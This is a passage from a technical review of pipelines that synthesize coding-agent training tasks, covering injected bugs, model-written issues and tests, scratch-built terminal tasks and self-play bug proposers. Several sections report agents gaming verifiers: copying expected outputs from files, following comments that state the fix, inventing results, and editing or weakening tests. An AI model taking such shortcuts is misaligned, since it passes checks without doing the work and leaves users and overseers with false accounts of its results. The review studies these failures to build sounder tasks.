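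Bugs in whole classes were harder to repair than bugs in single functions. The repair model failed to fix 94% of the class bugs and 87% of the function bugs. But the student model scored 9.7% after training on 400 trajectories from class bugs and 12.0% after training on 400 from function bugs.

The synthesized bugs looked realistic. Eleven people with Python experience saw real and synthesized bugs, each with its fix and error log, and correctly judged which kind they were seeing 55% of the time. They mistook more than half of the synthesized bugs for real ones. However, they judged short snippets, whereas an agent has to find the bug in a whole project.

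Most of these methods put the fault in one function or class, near the tests that fail. *SWE-Hub* (2026), from Baidu, describes an agent that tries to create faults whose symptoms appear elsewhere in the code. The agent chooses code that the tests exercise and other modules use, and picks a plausible motive for changing it, such as making it faster or simpler. It then rewrites a block so that it looks reasonable but breaks something the other modules depend on, such as a default value or the order of a list. It can also make coordinated changes to several modules so that they conflict with each other. A second agent writes the bug report, and a filter rejects reports that reveal the cause.

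This is still a request for a bug, though a disguised one, so the agent could keep introducing the same few kinds of bugs, as the agents in SWE-smith and BugPilot did. The paper gives no yields, solve rates or training results that would show whether it does.

### What the filter guarantees

All these systems use nearly the same rule to accept a bug: at least one test that passes on the original code must fail on the changed code.

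If a project's tests pass on the working code and fail after the code is broken, then the environment runs and the tests can detect the change. The task is also guaranteed to have a solution, because restoring the original code makes the tests pass again. Harvested tasks have a similar guarantee from the gold patch.

The rule does not guarantee that the bug report covers everything the tests require. In SWE-smith, the median task has six failing tests, and the model that writes the report is given the code of only one. Yang and colleagues do not check for vague reports or for reports that give away the solution, and they advise against using the tasks for evaluation.

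A failing test doesn't prove that the change is a bug. One of BugPilot's published examples comes from Pygments, a library that colors source code. A test there fails whenever the contrast of a color scheme improves, to remind developers to update the stored values. The new feature apparently improved a color scheme, and the pipeline recorded this as a bug. In another example, from Faker, a library that generates made-up data, the agent seems to have added a category of data called "technology". This broke a test that compares the categories with a fixed list, and the bug report describes the extra category as the problem. The obvious repair is to remove the new feature, which should pass the tests in any of these tasks, since the original code did. Tasks like these may also partly explain why agents solve fewer of the feature bugs.

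Rewriting can also produce doubtful cases. In one of Pham and colleagues' examples, the model encoded data as text with a different standard function from the original. The output differed slightly and a test failed, though a programmer who had only the docstring might have made the same choice.

The tests may also miss part of the damage, in which case a partial repair earns the reward. The rule also allows shallow bugs. SWE-Hub observes that a flipped comparison can satisfy it but teach an agent very little.

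Faults that no test detects never become tasks. These include many of the bugs that reach users, such as security weaknesses, because developers catch most of the bugs that tests can detect before they release the software. *CyberForge* (2026), which creates tasks about security weaknesses, instead requires the damaged code to pass every unit test. For ordinary bugs that are plausible but break no test, SWE-Hub proposes having a model write part of the verifier, by adding a test that passes on the original code and fails on the damaged code.

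## Writing descriptions and tests from real code changes

A pipeline can also start from a change that a programmer made and have a model write whatever the project's history lacks. In R2E-Gym, people found the problems and wrote the fixes, and a model wrote all the descriptions, as well as tests for changes that had none. Jain and colleagues call this way of writing descriptions back-translation, because the model works backward from a solution to the problem.

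### How R2E-Gym builds a task

SWE-bench starts from pull requests, but R2E-Gym starts from commits, the saved changes in a project's history. Many commits have no issue attached, so this gives over 2.5 times as many tasks as using GitHub issues alone. The pipeline keeps only commits that change at most five files and 100 lines outside the tests, and a language model then screens the commits that remain. These limits are meant to keep the tasks small, and they exclude most long jobs.

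Each old version of a project needs matching old versions of the libraries it uses. For pandas, a data-analysis library, one script tries Python 3.7 with one set of libraries, then 3.8 with another, then 3.10, and stops at the first combination that builds. Jain and colleagues describe this step as semi-manual and hard to scale.

If a commit came with tests, the pipeline selects the fail-to-pass ones, as SWE-bench does. Otherwise, a model is shown the correct patch and writes the tests. Seeing the patch should help the model test the right behavior, but it could also lead the model to test details specific to that patch.

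The last step is writing the issue. Models given only the code change tended to write generic descriptions. Human bug reports often include a failing example and its error output, so the researchers added these to the model's input, along with the commit message. Suppose the fix to `parse_duration` was a commit with no issue. The model would get the patch, the new test, and the output showing that the old code returned 3,600 for "1h30m" instead of 5,400. It would then write a report with a short example and the expected and actual results. The researchers told it not to name the tests or reveal the solution.

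The pipeline produced 8,135 tasks. For their experiments, Jain and colleagues used the 4,578 tasks from ten projects that are not in SWE-bench.

### Training on real and model-written issues

Jain and colleagues fine-tuned one model on 400 trajectories from tasks with real GitHub issues and another on 400 from their synthesized tasks. The model trained on real issues solved 28.0% of SWE-bench Verified and the other solved 27.8%, a difference of one task in 500. They conclude that synthesized tasks can be as useful for training as real ones.

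The result is encouraging, but it is a single pair of scores without error ranges. With 500 test tasks, chance alone can easily move a score of 28% by two points, so the comparison could miss a real difference of several points. It also seems to cover more than the descriptions, because according to one caption the result comes from synthesized issues and tests together.

Yang and colleagues isolated the effect of the description better. They took 600 SWE-smith tasks made by undoing real changes and gave each task four different descriptions: the original GitHub issue, a model-written issue, the code and output of one failing test, or a fixed template. The templates range from a bare statement that there is a bug to a list of the faulty files and functions with a failing test. They used the same teacher and small student as in their comparison of bugs, but trained the student on 259 passing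 trajectories for each type of description.

| Description | Tasks that the teacher solved, of 600 | Student's score on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Original issue | 319 or 328 | 7.8% (±1.8) |
| Model-written issue | 319 or 328 | 7.7% (±1.5) |
| Failing test and its output | 390 | 7.3% (±1.9) |
| Fixed template | 259 | 6.4% (±1.5) |

(The paper's own tables disagree about which of the first two conditions gave 319 and which 328.)

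All four error ranges overlap, and the widest gap is only seven tasks. The experiment therefore shows only that any difference between model-written and real issues was too small to detect with this student, not that the two are equally good. It also can't show that the templates are worse, though they appeared to be.

The description had a much clearer effect on how the student worked. The student tried to reproduce the bug in 379 of its 500 test runs after training on model-written issues, but in only 127 after training on tasks that showed a failing test. When the description already included a failing test, the teacher didn't need to write a script to trigger the bug, so the student had few examples of this step to imitate. Yang and colleagues attribute the lower score to this, which is plausible, but the score fell by less than the error range.

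### Leaks and omissions

Like a human-written description, a generated one can give away the solution or omit something the tests require. Avoiding both is hard because the model has to see the tests to describe everything they require, but the tests, and the patch it usually sees as well, contain details that can give away the solution.

One of R2E-Gym's published issues reports that the `thumbnail()` function in Pillow, an image library, calls `load()` before `draft()`, which stops `draft()` from working. A user would probably notice only that making thumbnails was slow or took a lot of memory. The issue does not state the fix, but its description of the cause suggests swapping the two calls.

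Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent such leaks in *SWE-rebench V2* by refining the prompt used to generate descriptions and adding a filter for suspicious cases. The dataset has 32,079 tasks with real issues in 20 programming languages, and more than 120,000 others whose descriptions a model wrote from a pull request and its patch.

A pull request's own text is an unreliable task description. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* that programmers often write this text after the fix, so it may describe the solution or refer to internal matters that a solver can't see. Their pipeline, Scale-SWE, made 100,000 tasks from real pull requests. One agent writes tests from the code change, then runs and revises them. Another agent, which can see those tests, then writes the description.

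The second agent needs the tests because they may call functions that do not exist in the starting code, like `get_annotation` in the faulty pylint task. Naming such a function in the description is usually worthwhile, even though it reveals part of how the reference solution divides the work. Badertdinov and colleagues have a model list the names and inputs of the functions that the tests call, with a brief description of each.

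Other omissions come from the instructions and input a pipeline gives its model. Jain and colleagues told their model to focus on the one or few most informative failing tests when there were several. This makes the issue readable, but it may leave out a requirement that only the other tests check. SWE-smith shows its model the code of only one failing test. *SWE-Hub* describes giving a model more, including the source code of the failing tests and the error traces, and having it write a report in the voice of a user.

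People also leave out requirements that the tests check, as the audits of SWE-bench found. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) gives an example in which the issue asks for a fix to a `TypeError`, but the hidden tests also require correct handling of a `ValueError`. A pipeline can at least compare every description with its tests before anyone uses the task, whereas people usually file GitHub issues before the tests exist.

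The training comparisons above are weak evidence about the effect of omissions, because they used only passing trajectories. If a description leaves out a requirement that the tests check, most attempts fail and are excluded from the student's training data. Reinforcement learning would keep those attempts and penalize the agent for them, even the ones that met every requirement in the description.

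### How developers really ask

GitHub issues are an odd model for task descriptions, because people rarely write to a coding agent the way they write an issue. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared 718 opening requests from real coding-agent sessions with 1,229 problem statements from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. A language model sorted the content of each text into categories such as the problem, the steps to reproduce it and the desired behavior.

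About 88% of the real requests contained little beyond the problem itself, compared with 7% of the benchmark texts. The researchers classed 87% of the real requests as casual and 94% of the benchmark texts as formal. Length differed less, with the real requests averaging 1,427 characters and four benchmarks averaging between 1,672 and 2,776.

The generated issues in R2E-Gym and SWE-smith can pass for GitHub issues, but they are probably closer to benchmark issues than to a request like "this crashes on empty input, fix it". R2E-Gym requires its model to describe the expected and actual behavior with example code. SWE-smith gives its model an issue from SWE-bench Verified to imitate, including its small talk and untidy formatting.

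To see whether the difference matters, Kim and colleagues rewrote 381 benchmark tasks to match the real requests, leaving the code and the tests alone. Seven models solved 6.4 percentage points fewer tasks on average. The researchers then varied style and content separately with four of the models:

- Changing only the style had no significant effect on any of the four.
- Removing the desired behavior from a bug report, so that only the problem remained, cost 8.0 points on average, and the loss was significant for every model.
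- Removing the steps to reproduce the bug or the details of the user's system brought no significant loss.
- Removing the reason for a feature request cost 3.4 points on average, though the effect was significant for only one model.

The formal tone of generated issues is therefore probably harmless. Their content is a bigger concern, because an agent that is always given the expected result during training gets little practice at working it out from the code. But some of the eight-point loss may come from the tests. They still check for one particular behavior after it has been removed from the request, so an agent that makes a different reasonable choice fails. Shortening descriptions to sound like real users can make sound training tasks faulty unless the missing behavior is clear from the project itself.

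### Varying the guidance on purpose

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a pipeline that varies how much each description gives away. A model turns pull requests into tasks at five levels of guidance:

| Level | What the description contains |
|---|---|
| Bare | One to three sentences, as someone might type them in a chat |
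| Concise | A title and a short description |
| Standard | Also a general plan and pointers to the files for setting up the project |
| Guided | Also a step-by-step plan and hints for testing |
| Detailed | Also the files and functions involved and the design decisions |

The level depends on the size of the change, though every level occurs at every size. Small changes get one of the two lowest levels 65% of the time, and large changes get one of the two highest just as often. The pipeline also varies whether the text is an instruction, an issue or a specification, and whether it is phrased as a direct request or as a maintainer's guidance to a contributor.

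At the higher levels, these descriptions contain hints that other pipelines try to filter out. The K2 Team included them because it did not check the agents' solutions and had no tests to reject bad ones. The hints were meant to make large tasks manageable, so that fewer of the trajectories would be wrong. An agent produced 2.3 million trajectories this way for an intermediate stage of training.

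The team carefully varied the text but overlooked the sandbox, where every project was in a folder called `/workspace`. The trained model kept looking for that folder when the project was somewhere else. In tasks that did not state the location, it used twice as many commands, and its pass rate fell by 40%. The team later varied the folder and added steps in which the agent checks where it is.

The K2 Team used a stricter process for reinforcement learning, where wrong rewards do more damage. After a model drafts a description, a second pass compares it with the pull request's tests and removes names that leaked from the fix, along with any claim that the tests do not check. Removing unchecked claims prevents an agent from earning the reward with only part of the requested work, but it does so by reducing what the task requires, which may drop something the original programmer cared about.

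An agent then attempts each task, and a model reviews the attempt for signs that the task is broken. If the description and the verifier don't match, the pipeline repairs one of them. To repair an unclear description, a model writes up to two new versions based on the failed attempt. The pipeline checks them for leaks, because the easiest way to raise the score is to reveal more, and accepts one only if a new attempt scores higher. The process yielded about 64,000 working environments, of which the team rated 38,000 good enough to use. *K2-Horizon* does not compare training on the rewritten descriptions with training on the original issues, so the value of the rewriting is hard to judge.

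### What tests and a model judge each catch

Jain and colleagues also used R2E-Gym to study how well generated tests and a model judge can pick out correct solutions. Their trained agent attempted each task in SWE-bench Verified 26 times. It solved 34.4% of the tasks on a single attempt. For 64.4% of the tasks, at least one of the 26 attempts was correct, so a perfect selector would have reached that score.

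One selector used new tests that a second agent wrote after reading the issue. It first ruled out patches that did worse on the project's existing tests, then chose the patch that passed the most new ones. It reached 43.7%. Because running the code gives direct evidence of its behavior, the new tests can expose a patch that looks fine but does the wrong thing. But for most tasks, fewer than a fifth of the new tests distinguished the best correct patch from the best wrong one, so many patches tied.

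The other selector was a model that read the issue, the full trajectory and the patch, then estimated the probability that the patch was correct. It reached 42.8%. Its scores rarely tie, so it can rank patches that all pass the same tests. The agent's claims about its own work can also mislead it. In one wrong solution for sympy, the model's attention was highest on passages where the agent said its fix worked.

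Most of the judge's gain from the trajectory seems to have come from the agent's actions and their results. The judge scored 41.4% without the agent's commentary and 37.6% when given only the patch. Jain and colleagues conclude that the judge relies heavily on the commentary, but these figures suggest a smaller role for it.

Combining the judge with the tests worked much better than using either alone. The combined selector kept the patches that the judge rated highest, chose the one that passed the most tests, and used the judge's score to break ties. It reached 51.0%, compared with 47.4% when it used only the project's existing tests, so the generated tests added 3.6 points despite their flaws. These tests were also harder to write than the ones in R2E-Gym's training tasks, because the agent had only the issue and the faulty code to work from. When a model writes a test for a training task,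 the test can be checked against the programmer's fix.

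## Tasks written entirely from scratch

When a model writes the whole task, it invents the problem, creates the files and the container, solves the task, and writes the tests that grade the solution. Task makers no longer need a suitable repository or commit, but they also can't check the tests against a programmer's fix, which was the only part of the task that someone outside the pipeline had already judged correct.

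Most of these pipelines make terminal tasks, and some start from very little input. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026), for example, describes giving a model a field, such as networking or games, and having it write a request that a user in that field might type. A feasibility check then removes requests that are unclear or need unavailable resources.

### How Meta-Task builds a task

Pan and colleagues have an agent write terminal tasks by working in a terminal itself. The agent runs on Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model. Its container holds an example task and placeholder files to fill in, and in some runs it can also download real code and data.

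Its instructions specify a technical field, a writing style and a difficulty level, drawn at random from 1,560 combinations. For more variety, an agent can first write a new field and style, starting from one of about 2,000 topics and one of about 120 style descriptions. The researchers mostly asked for the two highest levels of difficulty. A "hard" task must require specialized knowledge, take an expert at least 30 minutes, include a trap for naive solutions and have at least three separate checks.

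The agent then works in a loop:

1. It writes the description, the recipe for the container, the reference solution and the tests.
2. It runs the solution and then the tests.
3. It compares the parts. Every test should match a requirement in the description, every requirement should have a test, and the description should not reveal how to solve the task.
4. It fixes any problem and goes back to the second step.

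In one published task, the solver has to repair a faulty type checker, a program that works out what kind of data each expression in code produces. More than 85% of the task-writing agent's runs produced a complete task. The agent can't build the finished container itself, so it tests the solution in its own workspace, which may differ from the environment the solver gets.

### What a passing reference solution proves

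*FACET* formalizes the rule for accepting a task: the environment must build, the tests must fail at the start, the reference solution must run, and the tests must then pass. This rule tests the verifier on only two states, one it should reject and one it should accept. Passing shows that the solution and the tests agree with each other, but both may still not match the task description.

Suppose a model writes a task that asks for a website's daily visitor counts in Tokyo time. The server log records times in UTC, which is nine hours behind Tokyo, but the model's solution doesn't convert them and counts visitors by UTC date. The model runs the solution, gets 412 visitors for March 3, and writes a test that expects 412. The test fails at the start, because no output exists yet, and passes after the solution runs, so the pipeline accepts the task. But the test rejects agents that convert the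 times and rewards agents that don't. This could happen even if the model wrote the test without seeing the solution's output, because it could make the same mistake twice.

Harvested tasks go through almost the same check, which misses many of their faults too. But their reference solutions are changes that a project's maintainers accepted. In a task written from scratch, the main evidence that the solution is correct is that it passes tests written by the same model that wrote the solution.

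A high rate of agreement between solutions and tests can even be a bad sign. Suppose a model writes 1,000 tasks and gets the solution wrong in 100 of them. If it writes the tests independently, and they accept every correct solution and reject 80 of the wrong ones, 920 tasks remain, and 20 of these (about 2%) have a wrong solution. If the model instead copies the expected results from the solution's output, all 1,000 tasks pass and 100 (10%) have a wrong solution.

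*FACET* reports an experiment in which a model wrote the tests after the solution, before it, or together with it, starting from the same 100 ideas each time.

| Order | Tasks that reached validation | Valid at the first try |
|---|---|---|
| Solution, then tests | 99 | 46 (46.5%) |
| Tests, then solution | 91 | 22 (24.2%) |
| Everything at once | 96 | 36 (37.5%) |

When the model wrote the tests first, 56.5% of the failures came from mismatched assumptions between parts of the task. Many of these mismatches were probably trivial, such as two names for the same output file, and writing the solution first avoids losing those tasks. But a mismatch can also be the only sign that the model has misunderstood its own task, and writing the tests with the solution in view may hide that misunderstanding. "Valid" here means only that the parts agree, so the experiment can't show which order gives more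 accurate tests.

Tests that are too weak are especially hard to notice by running the reference solution, because it passes them too. In the *Tmax* pipeline, Gemini 3 Pro writes tasks from random combinations of attributes such as the field, the kind of user and the number of commands needed. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judged that 76.4% of the new tasks had verifiers too weak to enforce a correct solution. It also found that 10.9% had the answer somewhere in their starting files.

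These judgments come from a single model, but acting on them helped. GPT-5.6 Sol repaired the faulty tasks, and the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a 9-billion-parameter model separately on the original and repaired tasks. On Terminal-Bench Lite, an easier test set, the model scored 59.8% after training on the original tasks and 65.6% after training on the repaired ones. The gain on Terminal-Bench 2.1 was smaller, from 27.3% to 29.6%, and within the error ranges.

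Some developers don't even report whether the parts of a task agree with each other. *GLM-5* (2026), a technical report on a large Chinese model, describes making thousands of terminal tasks from a set of seed tasks and gives a success rate above 90% for building the containers. Building the container is only the first condition in FACET's rule. In *GLM-5*'s second pipeline, which starts from web pages, the agent that builds each task is also the first to evaluate it.

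### From 15,000 tasks to 3,221 trajectories

After the agent had written its tasks, Pan and colleagues had a teacher model attempt them and filtered the results.

| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Complete tasks | About 15,000 | – |
| Attempts by the teacher | 14,040 | About one per task |
| Attempts that passed the tests | 5,004 | 35.6% |
| Trajectories kept after a model's review | 3,221 | 64.4% |

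The teacher works from the description without seeing the tests, so if its solution passes, the description probably contains what the tests require. However, the teacher was Qwen3.5-397B, the same model that wrote the tasks. A model that failed to handle time zones when writing a task could easily make the same mistake when solving it, and the faulty task would then supply training data.

Some of the failed attempts may come from faulty tasks rather than hard ones. Tasks in *FACET* have almost 23 checks each. The teacher model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, satisfied 89% of the individual checks but passed only 21% of the tasks, and 54% of its failed attempts missed just one or two checks. *FACET* attributes this to agents overlooking small requirements, which is plausible, but overly strict checks would produce the same pattern. If each check had an independent 2% chance of wrongly rejecting good work,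 about 37% of tasks with 23 checks would contain at least one faulty check.

Meta-Task's last filter was meant to remove trajectories that pass the tests but teach bad habits. A model discarded trajectories in which the agent had copied an answer from a file, followed a comment that stated the fix, invented a result or done very little work. Many of the discarded trajectories relied on such comments or on files with the expected output, so the task writer had often left the answer where the agent could find it, despite its instructions.

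Pan and colleagues then fine-tuned two open models on the remaining trajectories. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Qwen3-32B's score rose from 4.1% to 31.8%, and Qwen3-14B's rose from 5.2% to 22.5%. Without the last filter, Qwen3-32B reached 28.5%. The difference is about three of the 89 tasks, and Pan and colleagues give no error ranges, so the value of the filter is uncertain. The overall gain is far too large to be chance, so the models did learn something useful from the trajectories. Part of the gain is due to the teacher model, which scores 52.5% on the same benchmark.

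### When a model reviews the tasks

Pan and colleagues also compared the quality of their tasks with that of other synthesized sets. They sampled 50 tasks per method and had Claude Opus 4.6 review them using Terminal-Bench's official procedure. The model first reads a task's description and judges whether Terminal-Bench would accept the idea. It then reads the whole task and marks it as passing or failing on 19 criteria, such as whether the tests match the instructions, whether the task is solvable and whether it resists cheating.

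Meta-Task's tasks met 66–72% of the criteria on average, the highest rate of any method, and the reviewer accepted 54–58% of its ideas. CLI-Gym, a pipeline that creates tasks by breaking working environments, had a higher share of its ideas accepted (64%), but its tasks met only 43% of the criteria because they lack solution scripts. The other methods scored lower than Meta-Task on both measures.

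The comparison included no human-built tasks, so it doesn't show whether 70% is close to what human authors achieve or far below it. Terminal-Bench's own tasks would have been an obvious choice, because the criteria come from that project.

The average also doesn't show which criteria a task fails. The 19 criteria include whether the task has typos and whether it is interesting, so a task could meet 18 of them and still have tests that contradict its description.

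A reviewer that only reads a task can miss faults that appear when someone solves it. To catch the time-zone mistake, Claude would have to work out the right answer itself or notice that the solution lacks a conversion. Pan and colleagues recognize this problem elsewhere in the paper, where they chose to filter trajectories instead of tasks because a model that judges code without seeing it run raises false alarms and misses real faults. The language models that audited Terminal-Bench 2.0 before its release also missed many of its faults.

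Claude Opus 4.6 had also written the example tasks that guided Meta-Task's agent. It may therefore have favored tasks that resemble its own work.

### When people review the tasks

*NexForge* (Zhao, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that defines each task before gathering any code or data. A model first researches what people do in a field, then writes a weighted list of task types, called a profile, and a set of scenarios, such as a company or workflow in which the work might arise. The pipeline combines a task type with a scenario, and agents then gather the materials and build the workspace.

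In one example, the task is to build, without internet access, a self-contained version of pMARS, a simulator for tournaments between small programs. Zhao and colleagues argue that a pipeline starting from the pMARS repository would more likely have produced a request to fix or add code.

About 45% of NexForge's terminal tasks adapt public repositories, so the model invents the work but often reuses existing materials. The tasks have no reference solution or verifier, so developers can use them to collect a teacher model's attempts for fine-tuning, but not for reinforcement learning.

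The researchers inspected 100 tasks by hand. They rated each from 1 to 5 on how clear the description was, how complete the materials were, whether the workspace ran, whether the difficulty was as intended, and whether the task leaked its solution. Most tasks scored at least 4 on every criterion, and none scored below 3 on any. The most common fault was in difficulty, with a few tasks requiring more work than their stated time allowed. They found no leaked solutions.

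The sample included tasks from two reduced versions of the pipeline. Tasks made without scenarios had the lowest quality, mainly because they came with fewer materials. Tasks made without the profile were individually good, but 78.5% of them were software engineering, compared with 54% in the full version. Fine-tuning on 2,000 tasks from each version gave these scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0:

| Version | Score |
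|---|---|
| Full pipeline | 43.8% (±4.3) |
| Without scenarios | 42.7% (±4.2) |
| Without the profile | 40.2% (±5.0) |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the mix of tasks mattered more than the quality of each one. The order of the scores fits that view, but the error ranges overlap too much to establish it.

The inspection could not cover test accuracy because there were no tests. Even so, fine-tuning on NexForge's terminal tasks raised Qwen3-32B to 32.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, about the same as Meta-Task's 31.8%. The comparison is not controlled, because NexForge used a different teacher, different agent software and more than twice as many trajectories. Still, the results show that a good score after fine-tuning is poor evidence that a task set has accurate verifiers.

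*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus and colleagues, 2026) studies simpler tasks, but it does include human-built ones. It presents AC/DC, a system in which a model keeps inventing new tasks for a changing population of other models. Each task is a question with a Python scoring function and has no container or repository. The model that writes a task also attempts it, and the system uses the attempt to find errors in the scoring function. The system later removes tasks that no model in the population can solve.

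Three expert reviewers judged 47 of these tasks and 49 from standard benchmarks, without knowing which were which. They rated 97.8% of the synthesized tasks as correct. (The count in the paper's appendix is 45 synthesized tasks, which fits better, since 44 of 45 is 97.8%.) They judged 69% of the synthesized tasks and 10% of the benchmark tasks to be unlike those in existing benchmarks.

In this study, "correct" meant that the task was clear, consistent and possible to solve. Reviewers were instructed to assess each task's definition, not its implementation, so the 97.8% does not cover the scoring functions. The paper gives no comparable figure for the benchmark tasks. There were only 94 assessments for 94 tasks, which suggests that one reviewer judged each task.

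An example from Dai and colleagues shows that a well-defined task can have unreliable scoring. The task asks for a proof of Bertrand's postulate, which states that for every whole number n above 1 there is a prime between n and 2n. The paper presents one model's answer as correct, but the proof fails. It constructs a large number and asserts that the number's prime factors must lie between n and 2n, when they can be much larger. A reviewer could rightly approve this task, because the request is clear and proofs exist, even though the system accepted a wrong answer to it.

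### Inventing whole software projects

*Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments* (Zhu, Gandhi and Neubig, 2025) applies the same approach to larger pieces of software, using a pipeline called SWE-Playground. A model proposes a command-line project that needs substantial algorithms, such as a compiler. It divides the project into tasks about the size of a pull request and lists what the tests for each task should check. One agent sets up the files without the main code, and another writes the tests. A solver then implements each task before the pipeline moves on to the next.

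The test writer doesn't see a solution, which gives the tests some independence. But it is told to make the tests as strict as possible. Zhu and colleagues found that solvers would rarely pass without reading the tests, so they let the solver see them after it has written its own. The pipeline restores the original test files before grading, so the solver can't pass by editing them.

Zhu and colleagues argue that test writing and implementation verify each other, because a mistake in either one makes the tests fail. This holds when only one of them is wrong. If the test writer misunderstands the project, a solver that has read the tests can follow the same mistake, and the task will pass.

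The researchers also adapted the projects for other kinds of work. They added bugs for agents to repair or to reproduce with a new test, and they emptied finished libraries for agents to rebuild. The 28 projects gave 704 trajectories, of which 280 came from the original tasks, 213 from repairing bugs, 183 from reproducing them and 28 from rebuilding libraries. Fine-tuning on this mixture gave mixed results compared with R2E-Gym and SWE-smith:

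| Training data | Trajectories | SWE-bench Verified, 7B model | SWE-bench Verified, 32B model | SWT-Bench, 7B model | SWT-Bench, 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.8% | 7.0% | 0.7% | 9.4% |
| R2E-Gym | 3,300 | 19.0% | 34.4% | 0.7% | 3.3% |
| SWE-smith | 2,000 (7B) or 5,000 (32B) | 15.2% | 40.2% | 0.0% | 13.8% |
| SWE-Playground | 704 | 17.0% | 31.2% | 4.5% | 18.1% |

On SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Playground came between R2E-Gym and SWE-smith with the smaller model and last with the larger one. It used far fewer trajectories, although each was almost three times as long as R2E-Gym's. On SWT-Bench, where agents write tests that reproduce reported bugs, it came first with both models. With the larger model, it also came first on Commit-0, a benchmark of rebuilding libraries, scoring 10.4% compared with 9.5% for R2E-Gym and 7.5% for SWE-smith.

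The lead on SWT-Bench probably comes from the kinds of tasks in the mixture rather than their quality. In 183 of the trajectories, the task is to reproduce a bug, which is the skill SWT-Bench tests, while R2E-Gym and SWE-smith focus on repair. When Zhu and colleagues trained the smaller model on only the 213 repair trajectories, it solved 0.7% of SWT-Bench, no more than before training. Inventing a whole project lets a developer choose which skills it exercises, and in this experiment that choice seems to have mattered more than where the code came from.

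## Tasks that a model sets for itself

SWE-smith, BugPilot and the other pipelines described so far make their tasks without regard to the agent that will train on them. In self-play, the model in training also makes the tasks. It alternates between two roles, a proposer that sets tasks and a solver that attempts them, and learns from rewards in both. This is meant to make the tasks harder as the solver gets better.

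### Three kinds of Python puzzle

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, tried this with very small programs. Their system started with no training tasks except one trivial function that returns its own input. Each task combines a short Python function, an input, and the output that the function gives for that input. The solver sees part of this and has to supply the rest. With the repaired version of `parse_duration`, the three kinds of task would look like this:

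- **Deduction.** The solver sees the function and the input "1h30m", and predicts the output, 5,400.
- **Abduction.** The solver sees the function and the output 5,400, and looks for an input that produces it. "90m" is as good an answer as "1h30m".
- **Induction.** The solver sees half of a set of inputs and outputs, along with a short message about the function. It writes a function that must also give the right outputs for the hidden half.

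A Python interpreter checks each proposed function by running it on its input and recording the output. The system rejects the proposal if the function crashes, uses a module that could do damage, or gives different results on two runs.

This avoids the problem in the time-zone example, where a model misunderstood its own task and wrote the mistake into the tests. In a deduction task, the model has to work out what a function does, not what it should do, so the recorded output is always the right answer. If `parse_duration` still dropped the minutes, the right answer would be 3,600. False acceptance is much of a risk only in induction, where a wrong function might fit all the hidden examples. Repair tasks can still have the time-zone problem, because their standard of correct behavior has to come from somewhere other than the code.

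The solver receives a reward for each correct answer. The proposer receives a reward of 1 − s, where s is the fraction of attempts at the task that the solver gets right, or nothing if s is 0 or 1. A task that the solver gets right a quarter of the time gives the proposer a reward of 0.75. The proposer also receives some of its earlier tasks, with an instruction to write something different.

Zhao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model this way. Its average score on three coding benchmarks rose from 56.6% to 61.6%, and its average on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 23.9% to 39.1%. The mean of the two averages was 1.8 points higher than that of any comparable model trained on curated problems.

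In coding alone, the self-play model led a model trained on 12,000 curated problems by only 0.3 points. Both models gained 5.0 points from training, but the one trained on curated problems started from a slightly weaker version of the same base model. So the self-made puzzles were about as useful as curated problems for learning to write short functions. The benchmarks did not test work on whole repositories. In mathematics, three of the four models trained on curated mathematics problems did better than the self-play model.

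### How the puzzles and the model change

Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, studied the same system during training. They collected 800 deduction questions from different stages and had the trained model answer each one eight times. The model solved the later questions less often and gave longer answers to them, so the proposer made its tasks harder over time.

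The model's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability over the possible next words, fell during training. A model with low entropy tends to produce the same few things. The proposer's entropy also fell, though it stayed above the solver's. The decline was slower overall when the researchers stopped training the proposer.

They also tried a proposer reward that peaks at a 50% solve rate. Attempts at the same task differ most at that rate, which in theory gives reinforcement learning the most to learn from, but accuracy dropped by 2%.

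When Chae and colleagues allowed many attempts at each benchmark problem, the untrained model solved at least as many problems as the trained one. Self-play seems mainly to have made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

### From puzzles to repositories

Self-play SWE-RL, which Wei and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, applies the idea to real software. The proposer starts in a container that holds a project and everything it needs to run. Nobody tells the proposer how to run the project's tests, so it has to explore the code and find out. It then breaks the code and submits five files:

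| File | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Bug patch | Breaks the working code |
| Test-weakening patch | Deletes or loosens tests that would reveal the bug |
| List of test files | Tells the system which files to restore before grading, so that the solver can't pass by editing them |
| Test script | Runs the chosen tests |
| Parser | Turns the output of the tests into a list of passes and failures |

The solver starts with both patches applied. Its instructions are the test-weakening patch in reverse and a fixed request to make the code pass. If the proposer had deleted the loop in `parse_duration` and the test for "1h30m", the solver would see that test as a proposed addition to the project. The system also erases the project's history so the solver can't look up the original code there.

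Wei and colleagues first tried having the model write bug reports in ordinary language. The reports tended to copy the tests, made little sense and became more and more alike. The researchers blame the limited language skills of their 32-billion-parameter model and a reward that did little to encourage good writing.

The proposer gets one of two instructions for making bugs. It either deletes substantial pieces of code or undoes past changes that it finds in the project's history. In both cases it then makes small adjustments so that the project still runs.

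### Checking the proposer's work

A bug becomes a task only if it meets seven conditions:

1. The listed test files exist in the original project and include every file that the test-weakening patch changes.
2. The parser reads the test output reliably.
3. The test script produces a minimum number of passing tests on the original code.
4. The bug patch changes a minimum number of files.
5. A minimum number of the passing tests fail once the bug is in place.
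6. The test-weakening patch hides at least some of these failures.
7. Every file in the bug patch contributes to the bug.

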